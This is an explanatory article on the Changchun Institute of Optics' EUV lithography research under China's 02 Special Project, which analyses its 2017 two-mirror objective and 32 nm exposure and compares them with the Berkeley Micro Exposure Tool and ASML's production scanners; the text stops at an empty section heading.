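# The Changchun Institute of Optics' EUV lithography project under China's 02 Special Project

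## EUV lithography and the origins of the Changchun project

The Changchun project was a Chinese state research effort in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method chipmakers use to print the finest layers of advanced chips. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work with six partner institutions. The 02 Special Project, China's national programme for chip-making equipment and processes, funded it. As its official title, "Research on key technologies of extreme ultraviolet lithography", suggests, the project aimed to master the mirrors, coatings and measurements that an EUV machine needs, not to build a machine for a chip factory. In June 2017 an expert panel approved the results, and CIOMP reported a two-mirror projection system and a line 32 nm wide in photoresist.

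### How EUV lithography prints a pattern

Lithography copies a pattern from a master plate, the mask, onto a silicon wafer. In projection lithography, optics between the two form a reduced image of the mask on the wafer. *从极紫外光刻发展看全球范围内的技术合作* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, describes the path of light through a present-day machine. Illumination optics shape the beam from a light source and direct it at the mask, where some areas send the light onward and others absorb it. The projection optics focus the remaining light onto photoresist, a light-sensitive film on the wafer. The light changes the chemistry of the film, and a developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, depending on the type of resist. Etching then transfers the pattern into the wafer.

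For decades the industry printed finer patterns by moving to shorter wavelengths, from 436 nm down to 193 nm. The step to 13.5 nm required a different kind of system, because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air. The whole light path therefore has to run in a vacuum. Lenses are unsuitable because they would absorb the light. They would also hardly bend it, since every material has a refractive index close to 1 at these wavelengths (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2002, *极紫外投影光刻原理装置的集成研究*).

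EUV systems therefore need mirrors, but an ordinary polished surface reflects very little EUV light that strikes it head-on. Multilayer mirrors reflect much more. They are stacks of thin alternating layers, usually of molybdenum and silicon, and each boundary reflects a little light. If each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, the reflections leave in step and add up to a strong one. An EUV mask is itself a multilayer mirror with an absorbing pattern on top. In *32nm节点极紫外光刻掩模的集成研制*, Du, Li and colleagues (2013) used 40 pairs of layers, each pair about 7 nm thick, for what they describe as China's first standard six-inch EUV mask. They gave 68% as the highest reflectivity anyone had reached. At that reflectivity, two mirrors pass on 46% of the light, and six pass on about 10%.

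The light source is also unusual. The Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of EUV production machines, generates the light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of tin. This turns the tin into plasma, a hot ionised gas that radiates EUV light in all directions, and a collector mirror gathers part of it.

### Resolution and wavefront error

The smallest feature that a projection system can print follows from a short formula:

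CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Li, Nan and colleagues (2023) define the symbols in *极紫外光刻机曝光系统光学设计研究与进展*, a review of EUV optical design. CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature that the system can image in the resist to the required quality. λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics deliver to the wafer. The process factor k₁ covers most other influences on CD, such as how light falls on the mask and how the resist behaves. Engineers can lower k₁ with various techniques, though Du and colleagues give 0.25 as the theoretical minimum.

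Jin and colleagues calculate a resolution of 65 nm for 13 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.1, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.5. With 193 nm light, the same aperture and k₁ would give 965 nm. A larger aperture also improves resolution, but it reduces the depth of focus and makes the mirrors harder to manufacture.

EUV lithography requires nearly perfect optics. Light from one point of the mask should leave the last mirror as a smooth spherical wave that converges on one point of the wafer, but real mirrors distort this wave. The wavefront error is the wave's departure from its ideal shape, measured in nanometres and usually stated as a root mean square (RMS), a kind of average over the whole wave. A bump on a mirror shifts the wave by roughly twice the bump's height, because it shortens the light's path both on the way in and on the way out.

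The tolerable error depends on the wavelength. For optics near the diffraction limit, Jin and colleagues allow an RMS error of one-fourteenth of a wavelength. That is 45 nm for red laser light at 633 nm, but slightly less than 1 nm for EUV light, and this limit covers the combined errors of all the mirrors and their alignment. This is the main reason EUV lithography is largely a problem of making and measuring mirrors.

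### CIOMP's apparatus of 2002

Du and colleagues date Chinese research on EUV optics to the late 1970s. CIOMP began its own work on EUV and X-ray imaging in the 1990s, covering light sources, ultra-smooth polishing and multilayer coatings. By 2000 three CIOMP researchers, Jin Chunshui, Wang Zhanshan and Cao Jianlin, had published a design for a small lithography apparatus. They called the technique "soft X-ray projection lithography", an older name for EUV lithography. Jin, Cao and two colleagues described the finished apparatus in 2002, and later Chinese reviews treat it as the country's first.

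The experiment was a bench test of the principle. A pulsed laser struck a copper target, producing a plasma that emitted light at 13 nm. Each pulse dug a pit in the metal, so the target rotated to expose a fresh surface for the next one. The light then struck a nickel-coated ellipsoidal mirror at a shallow angle, and the mirror concentrated it on the mask. This type of mirror is called a grazing-incidence condenser, and it works because even a plain metal surface reflects EUV light well at a shallow enough angle. The light passed through the mask, whereas in a modern machine it reflects off the mask.

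A Schwarzschild objective below the mask, made of two concentric spherical mirrors, projected the image at one-tenth scale onto a wafer coated with PMMA, an acrylic plastic that serves as a resist. Multilayer coatings on the two mirrors reflected about 60% of the light. Focusing was difficult because the depth of focus was less than a micrometre, so the team kept the wafer still and moved the mask. With a tenfold reduction, moving the mask by 100 micrometres shifts the image by only one.

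Jin and colleagues knew that a useful field, more than a millimetre wide with features below 0.1 micrometre, would require aspheric mirrors, whose curvature departs from a sphere in a controlled way. They wrote that they could not yet make aspheres accurately enough, so they used spherical mirrors. A Schwarzschild pair cancels the main optical errors with spheres alone, but only for a modest aperture and a tiny field. The English abstract of *Development of Elementary Arrangement for Exterme Ultraviolet Projection Lithography* (2002) gives the design goal as a resolution better than 0.1 micrometre over a field 0.1 mm across.

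Li and colleagues give the apparatus's printed features as 0.75 micrometre, at least seven times coarser than the design. Jin and colleagues measured the cause, a wavefront error of about 18 nm in the assembled objective, some twenty times their own limit. They traced it to ring-shaped errors on the mirror surfaces. Their interferometer, which measures a surface by comparing light waves, was not accurate enough to guide further polishing. They hoped to solve this with a point-diffraction interferometer, then under development at the institute, which uses a tiny pinhole to produce a nearly perfect reference wave.

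Other sources report finer printing. Du and colleagues, one of whom worked at CIOMP, credit the institute with 150 nm stripes in 2003. Yanqiu Li's conference slides, *EUVL activities in China* (2013), list a 250 nm resist pattern from a two-mirror CIOMP system and refer to a 2007 paper. These may be later exposures with improved optics, but neither source explains the difference. The 0.75 micrometre figure is the safest for the 2002 apparatus because it has the clearest origin. The reference list of the 2023 review, published in English as *Research and Progress on Optical Design of Exposure Systems*, leads back to Jin's 2003 thesis.

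Even at 150 nm, CIOMP would have been well behind American national laboratories, which had printed 100 nm features in 2001 with a four-mirror research machine whose field was 26 mm long. The exercise did give CIOMP a working light path from source to resist, and it showed clearly that the institute lacked aspheric mirrors and a way to measure them.

### The 02 Special Project

The opportunity to work on both came with China's science and technology plan for 2006–2020, which identified a number of "major projects", large state programmes for strategic products and technologies. Number 02 covers manufacturing equipment and complete processes for very large-scale integrated circuits, hence the name 02 Special Project.

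Under the 02 Special Project's usual process, an implementation office published a list of topics, ministries and provinces collected the applications, and expert reviewers chose a lead institution for each project, according to the National Science and Technology Major Project's *“极大规模集成电路制造装备及成套工艺”2011年项目指南*. CIOMP's project grew out of an earlier round, which may have run differently. Targets could be specific. The National Science and Technology Major Project's *“极大规模集成电路制造装备及成套工艺”国家科技重大专项2013年度课题申报指南* (2012) required one process-development project to bring two or three chip products to a yield of at least 50%, and required central government, local government and companies to share its cost in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.5.

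ASML delivered EUV test machines to research centres in Belgium and the United States in 2006. Two years later, the 02 Special Project listed EUV lithography as a key task within "forward-looking research" on equipment for the 32–22 nm generation, according to Zeng and colleagues. These numbers are technology nodes, the industry's labels for generations of chip processes, and not the measured size of any one feature. Liping Wang's *Optical system of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2010) still described EUV as a candidate for 32 nm and beyond, but by 2013 Du and colleagues expected factories to adopt it at 16 nm. The 32–22 nm label therefore shows where Chinese planners thought EUV would be needed, and is not a specification for what CIOMP had to build.

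A project of this kind ends with acceptance, a review in which an expert panel decides whether the researchers have met the targets in their contract. CIOMP has published little about its own review beyond the outcome, but the review of a sister project gives a good idea of the procedure. The Institute of Chemistry, Chinese Academy of Sciences, described the acceptance of its EUV photoresist project, also under the 02 Special Project, in *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收* (2018). The programme's office convened one panel for the technical work and another for the finances. The experts heard the project leaders, a test group's report on its on-site measurements and a financial report, and reviewed the documents. They then checked the results against the contract targets and agreed to pass the project.

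Acceptance is therefore more than a formality, at least where a test group makes its own measurements. But reviewers judge a project against its contract, so it can pass with results far behind the best in the world if the contract asked for no more. The funding programme also picks the reviewers, so they are less independent than a rival laboratory would be. In CIOMP's case, the programme and the project were closely connected. Cao Jianlin, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, had since served as vice-minister of science and technology, and by 2017 he headed the programme's lithography-machine effort. Ye Tianchun, the programme's chief technologist, directed the Institute of Microelectronics, one of the project's partners. These are reasons to treat acceptance as weaker evidence than published measurements, though they don't make the reported results doubtful in themselves.

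### The partners

Jin Chunshui led the CIOMP team. Zeng and colleagues name the six partner institutions, but no public document describes what each one did. Their publications on EUV lithography from those years are the best available guide. Xiangzhao Wang's slides from about 2015, *EUVL Activities in China*, cover much of this, and the table adds researchers' names where the sources give them.

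| Partner | Published EUV work | Researcher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Optics and Electronics | Designs for four- and six-mirror projection optics | Yang Xiong | Li and colleagues |
| Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics | Measurement of wavefront error; tin-droplet light source; mask simulation | Wang Xiangzhao | Wang |
| Institute of Microelectronics | Six-inch EUV mask | Xie Changqing | Du and colleagues |
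| Beijing Institute of Technology | Design of projection and illumination optics | Li Yanqiu | Li |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Light source using an electric discharge in xenon | No name given | Wang |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Light source using a laser and tin droplets | No name given | Wang |

The partners' project tasks are guesses based on their published work, and some are better supported than others. According to Li's slides, the national major project funded the design work in Beijing. But the mask paper acknowledges only grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, although one of its authors came from CIOMP and the mask was meant for a 32 nm projection system. Photoresist is not in the table because the Institute of Chemistry developed it in its own project.

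The budget is not public, either in total or by partner. The numerical targets in CIOMP's contract are also undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figures the institute announced in 2017 barely met those targets or comfortably beat them.

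## The two-mirror optics and the 32 nm exposure

The acceptance panel met in Changchun on 21 June 2017, and CIOMP published the outcome about two weeks later. It reported that eight years of work had produced a two-mirror projection objective with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm RMS. The team had built an exposure apparatus around this objective and used it to print a pattern with a 32 nm linewidth in photoresist, which CIOMP called a first for EUV lithography in China. Li and colleagues repeat these results in their 2023 review and describe the apparatus as small-field and static, meaning that the mask and wafer stay still during the exposure. They attribute the results to CIOMP, so their review does not confirm them independently.

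The 0.75 nm figure is for the assembled optics, while the 32 nm figure is for a printed result. CIOMP did not give the numerical aperture, reduction or field size, or identify the light source, mask or resist. Papers and conference slides provide some information on these points, but they predate the review and so cannot confirm which components ended up in the accepted apparatus.

### The design behind the objective

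In slides from about 2015, Xiangzhao Wang lists a CIOMP imaging system that is the best candidate for the design. It has a numerical aperture of 0.25, a field of 0.5 × 0.3 mm at the wafer, a fivefold reduction and a "composite" wavefront error of 0.23 nm RMS. Wang does not give the number of mirrors, but such a small field suits a two-mirror design. By comparison, a six-mirror objective that CIOMP designed for chip production in the same period has a field 26 mm long.

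The aperture also fits the printed result. In the resolution formula, a 32 nm feature at an aperture of 0.25 and a wavelength of 13.5 nm gives a k₁ of about 0.59, which is undemanding because the theoretical minimum is 0.25. An aperture of 0.1 would require a k₁ of 0.24, below that minimum, so the accepted objective very probably had a much larger aperture. The system in the slides is probably the accepted one, although CIOMP may have changed the design before building it.

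The main difficulty with this identification is that the 2017 wavefront error is three times the 2015 figure of 0.23 nm. But 0.23 nm is almost certainly a design value, the error that remains in a computer model with perfectly made and perfectly placed mirrors. CIOMP's designers also used the term "composite wavefront error" for a calculated result. *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Objective Design Based on Grouping and Graphical User Interface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which Jin Chunshui co-wrote, gives a composite error better than one-fiftieth of a wavelength, or 0.27 nm, for the six-mirror objective, which existed only as a design. It also gives a limit of 0.36 nm for the whole field, which suggests that "composite" means some kind of average over the field.

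A gap of this size between design and hardware is normal. In *Compensator Selection and Accuracy Analysis for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithographic Objective* (2015), Cao, Li and Sun at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of CIOMP's partners, simulated the assembly of an objective with an aperture of 0.33. They added random errors to the mirror positions, with tolerances as tight as 2 micrometres for spacing, 3 micrometres for sideways shifts and 5 microradians for tilt. They then used six adjustable parameters, called compensators, to reduce the resulting wavefront error as far as possible. Even with the spacing and sideways compensators accurate to 0.1 micrometre, they could predict only that the wavefront error would stay below 1 nm in 97.7% of cases. Li and colleagues cite designs of the same aperture with errors below 0.2 nm.

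The Maréchal approximation shows how much the difference matters for the image:

S ≈ exp[−(2πσ/λ)²]

Here σ is the RMS wavefront error and λ is the wavelength. S, the Strehl ratio, is the peak brightness of a point's image as a fraction of what perfect optics would give. An error of 0.23 nm gives about 99% of the ideal peak, and 0.75 nm gives about 89%. As a rough check, the formula gives 81% at 1 nm, close to the 82% that Marchetti, Soufli and colleagues (2013) calculated for an American two-mirror research objective, for which they specified an error below 1 nm.

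The objective CIOMP reported was noticeably worse than its design but still good. Its error was within the usual limit of one-fourteenth of a wavelength, which is 0.96 nm for EUV light, and was 24 times smaller than the 18 nm error of the 2002 apparatus. Optics of this quality, with an aperture of 0.25, should be able to print 32 nm lines, so the two figures CIOMP announced are consistent with each other, which is some evidence for both.

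### Shaping and measuring the mirrors

The wavefront figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the mirrors had to be. The squares of independent RMS errors add, so a design error of 0.23 nm and a total of 0.75 nm leave about 0.71 nm for manufacturing errors. If the two mirrors were perfectly aligned and contributed equally, each could add 0.50 nm to the wavefront error. Reflection roughly doubles a surface error, so each surface could depart from its intended shape by about 0.25 nm RMS, roughly the diameter of an atom. Any error in coating or alignment would make the requirement stricter.

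CIOMP announced that it had mastered the fabrication and testing of aspheric mirrors, but the announcement contains no surface measurements. The polishing results in Xiangzhao Wang's slides come from the National University of Defense Technology, which was not a partner in the project. Its researchers reached about 5 nm RMS with magnetorheological finishing, in which a magnetic field stiffens an abrasive fluid into a small polishing tool. They reached 0.314 nm with ion beam figuring, in which an ion beam removes atoms from the high spots. Two mirrors of that quality would produce a wavefront error of about 0.89 nm on their own. If the 0.75 nm figure is right, CIOMP's mirrors must have been somewhat better.

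The slides do include CIOMP's own figures for measurement, which limits polishing because polishers can only remove errors they can measure. Interferometers usually use a spherical reference wave, and an asphere departs too far from a sphere for a direct comparison, so CIOMP placed a computer-generated hologram in the beam. This fine diffraction pattern reshapes the wave to match the intended asphere. Any remaining difference should then be an error in the mirror, but errors in the hologram and its placement look the same. Xiangzhao Wang gives the testing error as 0.8 nm RMS, citing a 2014 doctoral thesis.

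That was not good enough for the accepted objective. An error of 0.8 nm in surface height corresponds to 1.6 nm in the wavefront, more than twice the reported total for both mirrors. Even if the figure already refers to the wavefront, it exceeds the 0.50 nm allowed for each mirror. This is another reason to read 0.23 nm as a calculated value. It also implies that CIOMP either improved its measurements between the thesis and the acceptance review or corrected the mirrors using a different method.

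The same slide lists one such method, rotational absolute testing, with a testing error of 0.1 nm. The operator measures the mirror in several orientations to separate its errors, which turn with it, from the instrument's, which stay in place. But a ring-shaped error centred on the axis looks the same in every orientation, so the method cannot show whether it comes from the mirror or the instrument. The 0.1 nm figure therefore leaves out ring-shaped errors, which had spoiled the 2002 objective, and CIOMP must have controlled them in some other way.

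### Coating and aligning the pair

The coating must preserve the mirrors' shape. A multilayer of 40 pairs adds roughly 280 nm to the surface, so an unintended variation of only 0.1% in total thickness across a mirror would move the top surface by 0.28 nm and use up the whole allowance for that mirror. The coating must also vary in thickness if the angle of the light changes much across the mirror, because the best thickness of each pair depends on this angle.

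CIOMP's publications show sustained work on coatings. Xiangzhao Wang's slides cite a patent on multilayer design and a model for analysing how multilayers affect an optical system. Jin Chunshui and two colleagues had also measured how molybdenum and silicon diffuse into each other, which blurs the boundaries that reflect the light. CIOMP did not announce the reflectivity or uniformity of the coatings on the two accepted mirrors.

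A later CIOMP simulation shows how much a mirror coating can change the wavefront error. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *高精密成像系统膜层引入的波像差*, added a uniform molybdenum-silicon coating to a model of a six-mirror objective with a numerical aperture of 0.25. The wavefront error rose from 0.016 to 0.842 wavelengths (about 0.2 nm to 11 nm). Most of the increase was tilt and defocus, so it harms the image less than the total suggests. Tilt mainly shifts, rescales and slightly distorts the image, and moving the wafer corrects a constant defocus. Engineers often subtract such terms before they quote a wavefront error, but CIOMP did not say whether it had done so for the 0.75 nm figure.

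In the final step, the team has to hold the two mirrors at the right distance, on a common axis and without relative tilt. The usual procedure is to measure the wave that leaves the complete objective, work out which misalignment would produce its errors, move a mirror and measure again. The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, another partner, had a point-diffraction interferometer for this, the type of instrument that CIOMP had been waiting for in 2002. Xiangzhao Wang of the Shanghai institute gives the interferometer's repeatability as one ten-thousandth of a wavelength at 532 nm, or about 0.05 nm.

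That would be more than enough to distinguish 0.75 nm from 1 nm. But repeatability only means that the instrument gives nearly the same answer each time, and that answer can still be wrong if the reference wave is imperfect. Green light at 532 nm also does not penetrate a multilayer the way EUV light does, so a measurement with it would miss some of the coating's effect. CIOMP did not disclose which instrument or wavelength produced the 0.75 nm figure, or whether the figure applies to the centre of the field or the whole field.

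### The mask and the resist

The mask used in the exposure may have been the 32 nm node mask that the Institute of Microelectronics had made by 2013. Li Chun of CIOMP co-authored the paper on that mask and had worked with Jin Chunshui on molybdenum-silicon multilayers, so CIOMP probably contributed the mask's reflective coating.

Du and colleagues covered the multilayer mirror with 20 nm of silicon dioxide to protect it during etching and 70 nm of chromium to absorb the light. EUV light strikes a reflective mask at an angle, so a thick absorber casts a shadow that shifts the printed lines and changes their width. In simulations, 50 nm of chromium absorbed too little light, while 70 and 90 nm both absorbed enough, so the team chose the thinner of the two. They drew the pattern with an electron beam and etched it into the chromium. The finished features measured less than 100 nm, and the team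 controlled their size to within 20 nm.

These figures would have been enough for the 2017 exposure. With a fivefold reduction, a 32 nm line on the wafer requires a 160 nm line on the mask. A 20 nm error on the mask becomes 4 nm on the wafer, an eighth of the linewidth, which is tolerable in a demonstration. But Du and colleagues reported no EUV exposure with the mask and no measurement of its reflectivity, and no published source links the mask to CIOMP's printed lines.

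The resist complicates the claim to a Chinese first. The Institute of Chemistry had a 32 nm pattern in its own EUV resist well before the acceptance review. Xiangzhao Wang's slides include an electron microscope image of the pattern, with a roughness below 2.5 nm, and cite a 2014 paper. The resist consisted of small molecules instead of the long polymer chains of a conventional resist.

The slides do not name the tool that printed this pattern. It may have been a projection system abroad, an electron-beam tool that writes lines directly, or an interference setup in which two EUV beams overlap to form stripes without projection optics. Resist chemists often use the last two to test a material without waiting for a lithography machine.

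In Chinese, CIOMP claimed the first 32 nm pattern made in China by EUV projection lithography, but its English version omitted "projection". The Chinese claim is compatible with the 2014 pattern unless the chemists used a Chinese projection tool, and no such tool capable of 32 nm is known from before CIOMP's. The broader English claim is harder to defend if the chemists used EUV interference lithography in China.

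It is unknown whether CIOMP printed its lines in the Institute of Chemistry's resist. The Institute of Chemistry developed the resist with the Academy's Technical Institute of Physics and Chemistry and a Beijing company, Kehua. Their project also built laboratory equipment to make a preliminary assessment of resists. The project passed acceptance in May 2018, eleven months after CIOMP's.

### What kind of line CIOMP printed

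CIOMP gave the width of its lines but not their spacing, which greatly affects how impressive the result is. The width of an isolated line depends partly on the dose of light. If the developer removes the exposed resist, a longer exposure widens the cleared areas and leaves a thinner line between them. An isolated line can therefore be narrower than the optics could resolve in a dense pattern, where the gaps are as wide as the lines. Li and colleagues mention a Japanese research system that printed isolated lines of 40 nm and dense lines of 60 nm. At the same ratio, an isolated 32 nm line would correspond to dense lines of about 48 nm.

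CIOMP's optics could probably have printed dense 32 nm lines. Such lines repeat every 64 nm, and a repeating pattern diffracts light at fixed angles. To image the pattern, the objective has to accept the first diffracted beam, whose angle has a sine equal to the wavelength divided by the repeat distance. For 13.5 nm light and a 64 nm repeat, the sine is 0.21, which is within the numerical aperture of 0.25. But CIOMP did not claim to have printed dense lines. It would have had good reason to mention them, so the omission is weak evidence that its lines were isolated or loosely spaced.

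CIOMP also published no dose or line roughness with the announcement, which it illustrated with a group photograph from the meeting. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exposure took a fraction of a second or many minutes, or how uniform the 32 nm width was along a line. CIOMP also did not say whether the lines came out at this width across the whole field or only in the best part of it. The acceptance panel may have seen all of these data. The basic claim is still plausible because k₁ is modest, and an objective with the reported quality and the probable aperture should print a 32 nm line without special techniques.

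### Linewidth and technology node

CIOMP's 32 nm is the width of a line in a layer of resist, not a chip process. The project's history makes the two easy to confuse because the Institute of Microelectronics designed its mask for the "32 nm node", which is a label for a generation of chip technology.

The name of a process node can differ widely from the size of the patterns printed at that node. According to *The Current Status and Technical Issues, and Future Prospect for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2018), an article on a Japanese research facility, the industry's roadmap called for 16 nm patterns at the "7 nm node" and 10 nm patterns at the "5 nm node". The width of a single printed line is therefore not enough to identify the node, nor can the width be read from the node's name.

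Making a chip also takes much more than printing a line. Manufacturers build a chip from dozens of patterned layers and must align each one with the layers below to within a few nanometres. The patterns include holes, corners and line ends as well as straight lines, and they must print correctly across the whole wafer with very few defects. Between exposures, other machines etch, deposit and implant material to make working transistors and wires. CIOMP reported one pattern in resist, the stage before any etching.

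## The distance from a production machine

CIOMP's apparatus is closely comparable to an American machine, the Micro Exposure Tool (MET), which began printing at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in March 2004. The MET's objective has two aspheric mirrors, a numerical aperture of 0.3 and a fivefold reduction, and it prints a static field of 0.6 × 0.2 mm. The CIOMP design that probably became the accepted objective has the same reduction, a slightly smaller aperture and a similar field area (0.15 mm², compared with the MET's 0.12 mm²).

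Laboratories build such tools to start research before production machines exist. In *EUV microexposures at the ALS using the 0.3-NA MET projection optics*, Naulleau, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) explain that these tools give up field size and speed to stay simple. The chip industry uses them to develop resists and study mask defects four to five years before a new generation of chips, according to Soufli, Bajt and colleagues (2008) in *Optics and multilayer coatings for EUVL systems*. Li and colleagues similarly describe CIOMP's apparatus as a platform for verifying key technologies and testing processes.

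### The Berkeley tool

Li and colleagues give a composite wavefront error of 0.4 nm for the Berkeley optics, but *EUV interferometric testing and alignment of the 0.3 NA MET optic* (Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues) reports a measured value of 0.55 nm. The lower figure is almost certainly a design value, because *Sub-diffraction-limited multilayer coatings* (Soufli, Hudyma and colleagues, 2007) gives 0.42 nm for the design with a reflective mask. The total allowance, including errors in manufacturing, mounting and alignment, was 0.64 nm.

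The 0.55 nm figure is a best case, measured at the centre of the field just after the final alignment in September 2003. The same set of measurements showed an error of 0.90 nm at one corner. A month later, although the team had barely touched the optics, the error had risen to 0.80 nm at the centre and 1.22 nm at the worst corner.

CIOMP's 0.75 nm is within this range. If that figure applies to the whole field, the Changchun objective was slightly better than Berkeley's at its best, just after alignment, but if it applies only to the centre, the Changchun objective was slightly worse. A finer ranking isn't possible because Goldberg and colleagues put the accuracy of their own measurements at only about 0.5 nm.

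The largest remaining error in the Berkeley optics was ring-shaped, the type that had spoiled CIOMP's 2002 objective. The German company Zeiss made the mirrors, and the team had expected a total error of only 0.17 nm based on Zeiss's measurements. A second measurement of one mirror, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, revealed the ring-shaped error. Even the leading manufacturer could apparently miss this type of error, which is a reason to have a second laboratory measure CIOMP's mirrors too.

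Berkeley was about twelve years ahead in printing. By 2005 Naulleau and colleagues had printed dense lines of 30 nm and, less cleanly, 25 nm, and they concluded that the limit was the resist rather than the optics. CIOMP completed its on-site tests by the end of November 2016, according to a notice that Li and colleagues cite. Around that time Berkeley was finishing a successor to the MET with a numerical aperture of 0.5. In *Development of a high numerical aperture EUV lithography tool*, Naulleau, Allezy and colleagues report that the successor has a wavefront error of 0.21 nm at the centre of the field and a resolution limit of 8 nm.

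The Berkeley team also printed an isolated 28.8 nm line from a mask pattern meant to give 50 nm, using the exposure to narrow the line. CIOMP's 32 nm line may have been isolated too.

However, Berkeley had Zeiss mirrors and got its light from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that supplies clean, steady EUV light. CIOMP reported that it had mastered mirror fabrication itself. For a country that wanted its own EUV industry, that skill was arguably worth more than the printed line.

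### ASML's machines

ASML built a complete EUV scanner more than a decade before CIOMP's acceptance review. Li and colleagues describe its Alpha Demo Tool of 2006 as a six-mirror system with an aperture of 0.25, the same as CIOMP's probable design. But it scanned a field of 26 × 33 mm, enough for a large chip. ASML (2006) announced that it had shipped two of these machines after meeting its targets for full-field scanning and for overlay, the alignment of one printed layer with another. Meiling, Boon and colleagues (2008) reported that researchers had used the tool to print one layer of an electrically working device.

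The production series followed. The table shows the specifications that Li and colleagues list, with the k₁ that each resolution implies at 13.5 nm.

| ASML model | Numerical aperture | Resolution | Wavefront error (RMS) | Implied k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3100 | 0.25 | 27 nm | below 0.8 nm | 0.50 |
| NXE:3300B | 0.33 | 22 nm | below 0.4 nm | 0.54 |
| NXE:3350B | 0.33 | 16 nm | below 0.3 nm | 0.39 |
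| NXE:3400B, NXE:3400C and NXE:3600D | 0.33 | 13 nm | below 0.2 nm | 0.32 |

The aperture grew only once in this series. After that, the resolution improved from 22 to 13 nm because ASML lowered k₁, partly through more flexible illumination. The NXE:3100 had one illumination setting, while machines from the NXE:3400B onwards can shape the light almost freely. A lower k₁ leaves less room for optical errors, so the wavefront had to improve as well.

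ASML's newer NXE:3800E processes more than 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the NXE:3600D, according to Paul van Gerven of the trade publication Bits&Chips. Its overlay error between machines is 0.9 nm, down from 1.1 nm. Current production models have a source power of 600 W, according to TechSpot. ASML expects about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, CGTN (2026) reported. ASML has developed a separate line of machines with a numerical aperture of 0.55.

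### Why 0.75 nm was easier to reach than 0.8 nm

The difficulty of reaching a given wavefront error depends on the aperture, the number of mirrors and the size of the field. CIOMP's objective looks as good as the optics of the NXE:3100 on wavefront error alone, but that comparison is misleading because it ignores these differences. An American two-mirror objective had reached 0.6 nm by the end of the 1990s, as Soufli and colleagues (2008) recount. But its aperture was only about 0.1, and the finest dense lines it printed were 70 nm wide.

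The NXE:3100 probably had the same aperture as CIOMP's objective, but three times as many mirrors. If the error is again split equally among the mirrors, but no design error is subtracted, CIOMP's 0.75 nm allows 0.53 nm for each of its two mirrors, while the NXE:3100's 0.8 nm allows only 0.33 nm for each of its six. The 0.2 nm limit of the latest machines in the table allows 0.08 nm per mirror, or about 0.04 nm of error in each surface.

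Scanner designers accept the extra mirrors because they need them to keep the image sharp over a wide field. A two-mirror system has few surfaces to adjust, so its image errors usually grow quickly away from the centre. This limit on field width may not be absolute, since Shintake (2024) proposes a two-mirror scanner with a field 20 mm wide in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* But that design exists only as a simulation, needs a projector two metres tall and has a numerical aperture of just 0.2.

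The difference in field size is enormous. Assuming that the accepted objective had the 0.5 × 0.3 mm field of the 2015 design, the number of static exposures needed to fill one scanner field is:

(26 × 33) / (0.5 × 0.3) = 858 / 0.15 ≈ 5,700

Covering a whole 300 mm wafer would take about 470,000 exposures. At one exposure a second, not counting the time to move the wafer, that would be five and a half days, compared with about 16 seconds on the NXE:3800E.

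The 5,700 figure overstates the gap in optics, however, because a scanner's mirrors image only a narrow strip at a time, and the moving stages sweep that strip along the full 26 × 33 mm field. In CIOMP's six-mirror design, the strip measures 26 × 2 mm, about 350 times the area of the static field. The remaining factor of about 16 comes from scanning.

Adding mirrors also reduces the light that reaches the wafer. At a reflectivity of about 70%, two mirrors pass about half the light and six pass about 12%, so a six-mirror objective needs about four times as much light at its entrance as a two-mirror one to deliver the same dose. The illumination optics add to the loss. Shintake counts four mirrors there and estimates that, at 65% reflectivity, all ten together pass only 1.3% of the light.

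The mirrors absorb most of the lost light, which heats and bends them. Li and colleagues describe a 2003 simulation of a six-mirror objective with an aperture of 0.25, running at 80 wafers an hour. In that simulation, heating alone added 0.7 nm to the wavefront error, almost as much as CIOMP's entire reported error. A later simulation at 100 wafers an hour gave a smaller effect, 0.32 nm, with one mirror warming by more than 8 °C. A static tool that only occasionally exposes a tiny field hardly has this problem.

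### Source power

ASML quotes the NXE:3800E's throughput at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. At that dose, one static field of 0.15 mm² needs 45 microjoules of EUV light. A millionth of a watt at the wafer would deliver that in 45 seconds, so CIOMP could have printed its lines with a very weak source.

A 300 mm wafer needs about 21 joules at the same dose. At 220 wafers an hour, that averages 1.3 W at the wafer, roughly 0.2% of what a 600 W source emits into the scanner. Almost all the rest is lost on the way or goes unused between exposures, which is why factories need such powerful sources.

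Chinese research on EUV light sources was at an early stage when CIOMP's project was nearing its end. Xiangzhao Wang's slides from about 2015 show a laser-and-tin experiment at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics that had produced light at 13.5 nm. Its generator released 20,000 tin droplets a second, each 100 micrometres across. The goal was 10 W at 50,000 to 100,000 pulses a second, but Wang gave no figure for the power achieved.

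Huazhong University of Science and Technology was studying the light from tin droplets and ways to detect the droplets in flight. Harbin Institute of Technology studied how the width of the discharge tube and the size of the plasma affect the output of a xenon source. *ASML takes first EUV preproduction tool order* (Montgomery, 2006) reports that ASML's first two Alpha Demo Tools also used low-power xenon sources. By 2008, both machines ran on tin.

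ASML's *Our business strategy* reports that the prototype system the company released in 2010 had a 1 W source. ASML reached 250 W in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour and the start of volume production, and demonstrated 1,000 W in April 2025. If throughput is proportional to source power, the Shanghai goal of 10 W would let the 2018 machine expose about five wafers an hour. That would be very useful for research but far too slow for a chip factory.

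### Stages, overlay and masks

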